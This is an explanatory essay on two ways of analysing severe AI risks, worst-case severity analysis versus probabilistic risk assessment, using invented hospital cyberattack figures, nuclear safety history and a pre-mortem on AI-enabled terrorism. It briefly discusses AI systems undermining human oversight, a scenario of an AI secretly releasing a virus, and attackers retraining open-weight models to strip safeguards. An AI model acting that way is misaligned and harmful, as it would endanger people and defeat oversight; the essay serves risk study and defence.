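# Assuming a Catastrophe or Estimating Its Probability: Two Ways to Analyse Severe AI Risks and Choose Safeguards

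## How bad and how likely: the two questions in risk analysis

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm it would cause. The nuclear and aerospace industries developed its quantitative form in the mid-twentieth century, and banks, insurers and chemical regulators now use their own versions. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to advanced AI. It is hard to apply there because the events that worry them most, such as a biological attack planned with AI help or the escape of AI systems from human control, have little or no historical record.

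An analyst can study such an event in two ways. In conditional severity analysis, the analyst assumes that the event occurs and works out its consequences, without weighting them by how likely the event is. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst breaks the route to harm into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines these probabilities with the size of the harm. The two methods can lead to opposite priorities, and people who work on AI risk disagree about how far to rely on each.

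### Risk as a set of triplets

Both methods are easiest to describe with the help of a definition that two consultants proposed more than forty years ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the analysis of any course of action to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The analyst answers them in a table. Each row holds a description of one scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of its damage (x). For a household, a row might read: a pan of oil catches fire, one chance in 2,000 per year, a ruined kitchen. Such a row is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

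R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A row in the table usually stands for a category of scenarios. "Pipe break" in a nuclear plant, for instance, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. No such table is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, objected that the scenarios on its list worried them less than the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row, numbered N+1, for everything else, and TU Delft's engineering textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still includes it. The analyst has to estimate a probability for that row too, and has at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in it has happened in all the years of operation so far.

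That evidence has some value for reactors of a stable design, but much less for AI systems, which developers replace every few months with more capable ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes combining scenario writing with the methods of insurance underwriters, argues that the central difficulty of AI risk analysis is that many possible catastrophes are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot list them and assign them probabilities.

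An analyst doing PRA fills in every column of the table. According to *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025), the analyst first lists the failure scenarios as completely as present knowledge allows, then computes the probability of each per year or per operation, assesses the outcomes separately, and finally combines the probabilities and outcomes into a distribution that shows the chance of losses above any given level.

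Conditional severity analysis leaves out probability. Kaplan and Garrick called what remains a "hazard", which they defined in a footnote as the set of pairs (s, x), the set of triplets with p removed. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Severity alone would wrongly rank the liner as more dangerous for a passenger, because its sinking would drown far more people.

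Conditional severity analysis has different names in different industries. Safety engineers call it worst-case analysis. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case accident scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible, "regardless of likelihood". They also recognise a milder version, the worst *credible* scenario, which must be reasonably believable and so requires a rough judgement of likelihood, though not a number. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a "worst-case release scenario analysis" for certain processes that involve toxic or flammable chemicals, where the worst case is the release whose effects would reach farthest. The EPA's *RMP Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* uses another name, consequence analysis.

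In banking, this kind of analysis is usually called a stress test. The US Federal Reserve estimates what large banks would lose in hypothetical recessions and uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold, according to its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*. The 2026 test covers 32 banks and assumes a severe global recession with added stress in property and corporate debt markets. The scenarios "are not forecasts", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026).

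### Severity, expected harm and the two kinds of AI catastrophe

A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from a source of danger to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses at small and medium-sized firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, and then attacks the firms with ransomware. Severity is the size of the harm if the event occurs, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. In this example, it would be the firms' financial losses.

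Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, summed over the possible outcomes. Because analysts usually state probability per year, expected harm is a rate, such as deaths per year or, in an example from TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, euros per year. The word "risk" normally covers both severity and probability. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the primary goal of risk assessment as understanding severity and likelihood.

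Much of the work on catastrophic AI risk concerns misuse or loss of control. Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose, for example in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. The categories can overlap, since a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

Definitions of loss of control also differ in scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, focus on active cases, in which AI systems undermine oversight and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They treat separately the passive case, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition. The difference affects any estimate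 of severity, because a sudden takeover and a gradual handover of decisions would do different damage over different periods. An analyst who assumes "loss of control" therefore assumes rather little unless the scenario specifies which kind.

### Two invented events in opposite order

Suppose a health ministry compares two dangers (the figures here are invented). Event A, the release of an engineered pathogen, would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any one year. Event B, a cyberattack that shuts down hospital computers, would kill 400 people and has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in any one year.

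| | Event A: engineered pathogen | Event B: attack on hospital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1,000,000 deaths | 400 deaths |
| Probability per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected harm | 100 deaths per year | 200 deaths per year |
| Rank by severity | First | Second |
| Rank by expected harm | Second | First |

A is 2,500 times as severe as B, but B has twice the expected harm. The ranking by expected harm is much less robust. The two risks are equal on that measure if the probability of A is 1 in 5,000, and at 1 in 1,000 the expected harm from A would be 1,000 deaths per year, five times the figure for B. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell a 1-in-10,000 event from a 1-in-1,000 event when neither has ever happened.

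The ranking by severity is more stable, but only because it ignores the uncertain probabilities. It would stay the same even if A had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, which would make its expected harm one death per thousand years.

Expected harm is also only one way to read a completed table. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss whenever the two products match. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. In the ministry's case, the chance of at least 400 deaths in a year is about one half, and the chance of more than 400 is 1 in 10,000. Someone looking at that curve may still choose to deal with A first. Paté-Cornell likewise calls expected value insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives the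 extremes more weight than an average does. The reversal in the table therefore comes from multiplying probability by consequence, and an analyst using PRA need not treat the result as decisive.

### Randomness and epistemic uncertainty

An analyst can be unsure about an event for two reasons. One is randomness. A commuter who has taken the 7.40 train for ten years knows that it runs late about one morning in five, but she cannot tell whether it will be late tomorrow, and another ten years of commuting would not help. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how something works. If she moves to a new city, she has no idea on her first morning whether the local train runs late one day in fifty or every other day, but a few weeks of commuting will reduce that uncertainty.

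Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the rate at which something happens over repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. The commuter in the new city considers some frequencies of late trains more probable than others. In the fuller version of their definition, each row of the risk table has a probability distribution over frequencies instead of a single number.

The spread of plausible frequencies can change how risks rank. If the health ministry finds annual frequencies of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible for event A, their average is 0.00055 and the expected harm is 550 deaths per year, well above the 200 for event B. The higher frequency accounts for 500 of the 550 deaths, so an even chance that it is correct is enough to rank A first.

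In AI the uncertainty is largely epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace it to sparse historical data, gaps in risk analysis, outside researchers' lack of access to models, and the way developers make these systems. Developers train a model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, whereas conventional engineers assemble parts designed for specific functions. Touzet and colleagues expect the uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI in this way, partly because nobody can be certain from a model's behaviour in the laboratory how it will behave elsewhere.

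### The dispute over unprecedented events

Analysts disagree about whether to fill in the probability column under these conditions. One side holds that no trustworthy probabilities exist for unprecedented AI events. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a loss of control would be extremely severe and that its likelihood is very hard to determine. They therefore favour the precautionary principle, which calls for evaluating the risk carefully before taking it and avoiding innovation in potentially catastrophic ways. They cite earlier uses of the principle in biology, for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and in geoengineering.

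Numerical scores can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Advocates of PRA want numbers for these same purposes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. This assumption suits a reactor with well-understood components better than a general-purpose AI system operating in an open-ended environment.

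The other side replies that somebody has to set priorities, and that severity alone is a poor guide because many imaginable events would kill a million people. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point, although they have doubts about the classical method. They observe that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that without ways to attach probabilities to its scenarios, it is hard to use for ranking safeguards or comparing policies. Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

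Paté-Cornell also objects that purely verbal analysis generally misses how one failure makes another more likely. Her example is three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did much more damage together than they would have done one after another. Kaplan and Garrick thought a lack of data was a bad reason to avoid using probability. Probability in their sense expresses incomplete knowledge, so when there is too little data, there is "nothing else one can do but use probability".

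Precaution needs some minimum probability, or it would apply equally to every disaster anyone can describe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues supply one by citing surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI above 10 per cent.

Estimating the probability of loss of control is also difficult because experts disagree widely about it, even though they share much of the published evidence. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The disagreement stems from different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Until evidence narrows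 these differences, any estimate will depend heavily on which expert makes it.

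## Assuming the event: how conditional severity analysis works

Engineers, bank supervisors and insurers have each developed their own version of conditional severity analysis. Most involve choosing the event, setting its starting conditions, deciding which defences fail, tracing the harm, measuring it, and finding where it could be reduced.

### From the assumed event to the points where harm can be cut

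One example is the attack on hospital computers that the health ministry listed (the figures are again invented). "A cyberattack on hospitals" is too broad to analyse, because it covers anything from a defaced website to a regional shutdown. The analyst therefore narrows it to an attack in which criminals encrypt the patient records of a network of three hospitals and demand a ransom. She sets the attack on a Monday in January, when the wards are nearly full and 40 emergency ambulances arrive each day, so it would do more harm than the same attack in June.

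She then decides which defences fail. In her scenario, the security software misses the intrusion and the attackers wipe the on-site backups, but a copy in another city survives. Staff need nine days to restore the records from that copy, and ambulances go to hospitals farther away in the meantime.

Over nine days, that means 360 longer ambulance journeys. If the delay kills one patient in 60, six people die. The attack also fills neighbouring emergency departments, so their own patients wait longer, and the analyst estimates four extra deaths there. The severity is therefore ten deaths. That measure leaves out cancelled operations, lost wages and the ransom, which would all count if she measured severity in money.

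Finally, she changes one assumption at a time. If the staff could restore the records in three days, the diverted ambulances would cause two deaths instead of six. If the copy in the other city also failed and rebuilding took 30 days, they would cause 20. The ministry can see from this, without estimating how likely the attack is, that the harm depends largely on how long restoration takes. It still cannot tell whether faster restoration is a better use of money than, for example, flood defences.

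The example also shows how much the estimated death toll depends on which defences the analyst assumes will fail. Assuming that one more backup fails raises the number of ambulance deaths from six to 20, even though nothing about the attackers has changed.

### WASH-740 and the reactor upwind of a city

A well-known early case is *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), published in 1957 by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the subtitle, the AEC described the accidents under study as "theoretically possible but highly improbable".

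The analysts assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city and small by later standards. For the worst case, they assumed that it suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. They then estimated how far the radioactive material would spread and what it would do to people and property. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the upper estimates at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and 7 billion dollars of property damage. The contaminated area could reach 150,000 square miles, slightly less than the area of California.

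The AEC did ask experts how likely the accident was. They considered its probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. At one in a million, the expected number of immediate deaths would be 0.0034 per reactor per year, or about one death in 300 years of operation. Few readers made that calculation, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths. Dixy Lee Ray, a later chairman of the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

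In 1964, the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy asked for an update, which the American Nuclear Society calls a major mistake. Power reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the estimates rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and 17 billion dollars. The AEC eventually answered its critics with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated probabilities in detail. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns* reports that the study's worst case was 3,300 prompt deaths, very close to the 1957 figure. The study made nuclear power look safer mainly by estimating that such an accident was extremely unlikely.

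WASH-740 was useful for estimating how much insurance a reactor operator might need, a question Congress faced at the time. It was much less useful for preventing accidents. The analysts had assumed that the cooling and the containment would fail together, so their results could not show which was more likely to fail or why.

### Four later forms

The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of the main emergencies the country could face, describes most risks using a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, the 2023 edition assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of the sick would die, or about 840,000 people. Officials then score each scenario for impact and likelihood, so the register uses conditional severity analysis as one stage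 of a wider assessment.

The US Federal Reserve's stress tests, described earlier, set a legal requirement directly from an assumed recession. The scenario specifies how unemployment, house prices and other variables would change, and a bank that would lose more under those conditions generally has to hold more capital. Because the tests apply the same recession to every bank, supervisors can compare the results even if that recession never happens.

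Lloyd's of London, an insurance market made up of many separate syndicates, also prescribes the events to be analysed. Its "realistic disaster scenarios" have included a Florida hurricane, a Californian earthquake and a bomb in Manhattan. Each syndicate reports what it would lose before and after reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Lloyd's can then identify events that would cause losses at many syndicates at once, even if each syndicate looks sound on its own. The US government similarly asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes extending that exercise to the most severe AI risks.

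The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for power grids and other infrastructure. An organisation using this method first lists the few events that would stop it from doing its essential job, such as the destruction of transformers that take a year to replace. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into its network. Engineers then map the systems involved, work out what the attacker would have to do to cause each event, and try to make that impossible. For example, they might fit a mechanical device that shuts a machine down when it spins too fast and that no software can override.

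The four forms treat defences differently. Lloyd's and the Fed mostly test whether an institution has enough money to absorb the loss. The laboratory's method assumes that attackers will get in and focuses on what they can break. Of the four, it comes closest to what an AI developer would need for analysing misuse, because it models a deliberate opponent who looks for the weakest point.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

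A pre-mortem works backwards from the assumed event to its causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the term for an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from the Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School, applies this method to an attack that has not happened. The paper appeared on 15 October 2026, and its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who has interviewed former members of the armed group Boko Haram.

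In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that a terrorist attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from how certain laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, define critical incidents and risks.

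The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event. It concentrates on biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which AI companies and government institutes already test for. The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. Casper thinks models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are far better than people at persistent attacks and at finding vulnerabilities, and that large attacks on infrastructure might not require much more capable models. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. However, plotters in India consulted AI models about making compounds such as ricin.

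Casper next considers which model the attackers would use. A model's weights are the numbers its developer fits during training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private, and so controls all access to the model and can add several safeguards. Casper thinks using all of these safeguards can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure. He therefore expects the first major event to involve either a closed-weight model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

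Open-weight models give attackers more options. Someone could use the model as released, retrain it to remove its safeguards for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, or download a version that someone else has modified. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, finds about 15,000 that users have "uncensored". Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), given eleven months before the pre-mortem, put the number at about 7,000. The two counts may use different search terms, but it is hard to explain so large an increase by the counting method alone.

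He also estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months. If so, an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could appear around Christmas 2026. This gives the argument a deadline, since nobody can recall weights once people download them.

The safeguards Casper recommends for closed models begin during training. A model cannot be as useful as possible to virologists and also be useless to someone making a pathogen, so developers should limit what it can do, largely by removing hazardous biological research from the training data. They should also train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them. The best current methods use more than a million hours of computing time on specialised chips to find weaknesses automatically and train against them.

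After release, the developer should monitor users' questions, the model's answers and its behaviour over long sequences of actions. The developer should also watch for users who repeatedly ask about biological hazards, and may restrict their access without telling them. Casper knows of no attack that defeats all these measures when a developer applies the best version of each.

Casper describes the tools for open models as far fewer and less reliable than those for closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that open models can be attacked in more ways and that researchers have studied the defences less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to test for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm. It also calls for careful filtering of training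 data and for tools that trace harmful models already in circulation. In his 2025 talk, Casper said that filtering made models roughly ten times as resistant to tampering. Even so, current techniques by his account withstood a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at best, and an attacker with a modest budget can run many more.

The pre-mortem is an unusual example of conditional severity analysis because it accounts for severity mainly through its definition of the event. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills a million would both qualify. The paper is therefore better suited to finding preventive safeguards, which make an attack less likely, than to deciding how many hospital beds or spare transformers a country needs. Casper wants governments to make incidents rarer and also "more endurable", but the second goal would require a separate estimate of the damage.

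The paper concludes with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. The predictions improve on most scenario writing because readers can check later whether the analysis was right. However, they mostly concern the form of the attack, so a decade without an attack would leave them largely untested.

### Plausibility is already a judgement of likelihood

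Conditional severity analysis sets probability aside only after the analyst has used it to choose the event. WASH-740 shows how easy this is to miss. The AEC's own abstract refers to the "worst possible" accidents, while the Environment & Society Portal describes the report's subject as the "maximum credible" accident. Moving from "possible" to "credible" means discarding some accidents as too unlikely. The British register openly sets aside highly unlikely variations. Casper also makes a forecast, though without a percentage, when he says that the trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

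Such a hidden judgement can direct attention to the wrong event. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the focus on weapons of mass destruction neglects conventional attacks, which are more likely. In its example, militants who speak Bambara, a West African language, use AI translation to learn how to operate and maintain a machine gun. The extra firepower helps them capture more weapons, which AI then helps them use.

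Similar things have already happened. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (also carried by Homeland Security Newswire), Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, who said the group had used leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. According to the article, none of these cases has amounted to a mass-casualty attack. If AI helped a group kill three more people in each of 100 raids, 300 more people would die, but possibly no single raid would meet the pre-mortem's definition.

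Other researchers expect this gradual pattern. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda or operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up to large effects.

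Britain's official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic found in 2024 that the government had prepared mainly for one scenario, pandemic influenza, which turned out to be the wrong one. The inquiry recommended moving away from single worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios.

Defenders of the method accept much of this and respond by assuming more events. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) plans for a varied set of AI crises and favours capabilities that would help in many of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* similarly recommends policies that would work in several possible futures. Defenders can also point out that an analyst needs far less knowledge to decide that an event deserves study than to put its chance at 2 per cent a year. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* illustrates the distinction with people who insure their houses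 against floods without predicting one.

This is a good answer as long as the analyst states what she left out and why. The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks, because the price of flood insurance depends on an estimate of how often houses flood.

### How bad to make the worst case

Once an analyst has chosen an event, she can nearly always imagine a worse version of it. WASH-740's reactor could have stood 10 miles from the city instead of 30, or the wind could have carried the material over two cities. Physics set some limits, because a reactor of a given size contains a known amount of radioactive material. The estimates therefore rose when reactors grew.

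AI has no comparable inventory. An analyst who keeps asking whether a scenario could be worse will often end up at human extinction, whether she started with a pathogen, a war or an escaped AI system. The scenarios then all have the same severity, so the method can no longer rank them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which estimates the economic cost of other researchers' scenarios, shows how much the stopping point matters. In one scenario, an AI system secretly prepares and releases a contagious virus, and "a significant number of people could die" before a vaccine is ready. The *Playbook* assumes a death rate like that of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europeans, and estimates the cost at 120 trillion dollars. The original wording would also fit the influenza pandemic of 1918, whose death rate would have produced a far lower estimate.

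Defenders reply that institutions can set a limit by convention. In its 2013 policy on scenario design, the Federal Reserve generally called for unemployment to rise by three to five percentage points in the severe scenario, and to reach at least 10 per cent. The rule is based on past recessions and stops officials from assuming ever-deeper slumps. The pre-mortem's thresholds also come from outside the analysis, although they set a minimum rather than a maximum.

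An analyst can also stop increasing a scenario's severity once doing so would no longer change the decision. If a region has 200 intensive-care beds and is considering 100 more, its decision about those beds would be the same with 300 critically ill patients as with 30,000. The larger scenario matters only if the region is considering other measures, such as vaccines or an agreement with its neighbours. For AI, this rule is more useful than copying the Fed's, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to derive a convention.

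### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A scenario needs detail, because nobody can trace the effects of an unspecified attack. But each added detail makes the scenario less probable, while often making it more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a suspension was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. If an AI scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a chance of about one in three.

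The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the harm a compelling scenario can cause. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes how senior officials became preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, and how the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the false belief that it had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, while terrorists produced only crude weapons of mass destruction.

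The preoccupation came partly from real events. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy reports that anthrax letters sent in October 2001 strongly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. On AI, the Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and are based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use.

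Defenders also have historical examples. In a 1962 foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Lidovky.cz's *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence*, a Czech commentary, applies his remark to both the 2001 attacks and AI. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) notes that the official commission on those attacks blamed a "failure of imagination". On this view, an event nobody has pictured gets too little attention, and a vivid scenario corrects this. Even the article on post-2001 hype accepts that AI and synthetic biology may let terrorists create pathogens that earlier groups could not.

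Both sets of examples are selective. The attack on Pearl Harbor happened, so it supports imagination, while Iraq supports caution because the weapons did not exist. An analyst cannot use these cases to estimate how often vivid scenarios come true.

A stronger defence is that assuming an event can expose weaknesses whether or not the event is likely. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue for planning as though an AI crisis will come, because national leaders rarely choose the crises they face. RAND, the research institute where they work, runs games on this principle. In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players had trouble establishing who was responsible in time to act,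 and communication between federal and state officials was poor. A government could fix both problems without believing that this particular campaign was coming, and the fixes would help in other emergencies.

Detail also makes a story easier to check. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the pathways to catastrophe instead of trading overall probabilities of doom. It draws on years of studying claims of environmental catastrophe, and finds that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and that workable remedies are closer at hand than either side assumes. An analyst who has to write down every step may find one that does not work, which a reader who sees only the finished story is less likely to notice.

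### The spread of harm after the event

The same accident or attack can do very different amounts of damage, and a single severity figure does not show that range. WASH-740's 3,400 deaths were an upper figure, and the report also considered cases in which nobody outside the plant died. Location alone can make a large difference. Sandia National Laboratories calculated in 1982 that the worst accident at one Arkansas reactor would cause 1,190 early deaths, while the worst at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania would cause 19,000, about 16 times as many. The Canadian campaign group CCNR has republished these figures.

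The estimates for AI vary at least as widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also estimates the cost of a scenario in which an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict by launching jamming drones. One estimate of the loss is 1 per cent of world output, or about a trillion dollars, and another is 10 per cent. For the pandemic, the *Playbook* gives a range of 100 to 140 trillion dollars, which seems too narrow because the death rate it is based on ranges from 30 to 60 per cent.

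The spread is especially hard to handle if it has a long tail, meaning that outcomes far worse than the typical one are rare but not negligible. A simple mathematical model makes this clear. Suppose that an attack has already killed at least 50 people, and that the chance of its killing more than x people is

P(deaths > x, given the attack) = (50 / x)^α, for x of 50 or more

A lower value of α means a longer tail. The table compares two values, chosen only for illustration.

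| | α = 2 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 71 | 89 |
| Deaths exceeded in 1 attack in 100 | 500 | 2,320 |
| Average deaths | 100 | 300 |
| Share of all deaths due to the worst 1 per cent of attacks | 10 per cent | 46 per cent |

The typical attack is similar in both columns, so an analyst who had seen only a handful of cases could hardly tell which column was correct. Yet the average is three times as high in the second column, where the deadliest 1% of attacks cause almost half the deaths. At α = 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. In reality, population size caps the number of deaths, but the average then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap.

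Insurers have particular reason to worry about such tails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that AI incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the largest possible loss from a single incident appears to be rising. It warns that AI-enabled catastrophes could cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Insurers normally protect themselves by selling many policies, so that premiums from the majority pay for the losses of a few. But when one loss can exceed everything else in the portfolio, each new policy may add more catastrophe exposure than its premium can cover.

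Severity can be harder to judge than some parts of likelihood. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) assesses how AI might change three components of the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, including severity. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to increase the other two components, but rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility". This counts against the common assumption that analysts can measure the damage confidently and need to guess only at the probability.

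Defenders can reply by presenting several levels of severity, as WASH-740 did, instead of a single worst case. Describing the full range requires estimating how probable each outcome is once the event has happened, and sometimes there is much better evidence for this than for the probability of the event itself. Engineers in 1957 had never seen a large power reactor fail, but they had records of wind and population. Epidemiologists can model how a known pathogen would spread through a city without knowing who might release it or whether anyone will. Analysts have no such records for an AI system acting outside human control, and the range of possible harm remains very wide even after they assume the event.

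## Estimating every step: how probabilistic risk assessment works

WASH-740 assumed that a reactor's cooling and containment would fail, whereas an analyst doing PRA has to explain how they could fail and estimate how often they would. She breaks the accident into events small enough to estimate, usually with diagrams called fault trees and event trees.

### Working backwards and forwards from a failure

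A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards. The analyst lists the events that could directly cause the outcome, then the causes of those events, and stops when she reaches something whose probability she can estimate. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

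AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula works out the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from 1.

In the three-hospital network from the previous section, the unwanted outcome is that criminals lock the patient records and the hospitals have to turn ambulances away. The criminals must get into the network, evade the security software and wipe the on-site backups, so an AND gate joins these three events. They can get in by fooling an employee with a phishing email or by exploiting a server that nobody has updated, so an OR gate joins those two. The probabilities below are invented and apply to a single attempt.

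| Event | How the analyst gets the figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An employee falls for a phishing email | Estimate | 0.20 |
| An outdated server lets the attackers in | Estimate | 0.10 |
| The attackers get in | OR gate: 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.28 |
| The security software misses them | Estimate | 0.20 |
| They wipe the on-site backups | Estimate | 0.50 |
| The hospitals shut down | AND gate: 0.28 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.028 |

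If criminals make four attempts a year, the analyst should expect 4 × 0.028 = 0.112 shutdowns per year. The probability of at least one shutdown in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁴, or about 10.7 per cent. This is slightly lower than the expected number because a few years would have more than one shutdown.

The tree also shows which defences matter most. Safety engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome. This tree has two. One includes the phishing email and the other the outdated server, and both include the failure of the security software and the loss of the backups. Better backups would therefore help against either route. Updating every server would leave the phishing route open and reduce the probability of a shutdown only from 0.028 to 0.020.

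An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a defence could work or fail. Here the initiating event is the shutdown. The table uses the previous section's estimates of deaths from diverted ambulances. Suppose the copy in the other city survives 90 per cent of the time, and staff with a surviving copy complete the three-day restoration 30 per cent of the time.

| Copy in the other city | Time to restore | Share of shutdowns | Deaths | Share × deaths |
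|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 3 days | 0.27 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Survives | 9 days | 0.63 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Fails | 30 days | 0.10 | 20 | 2.00 |

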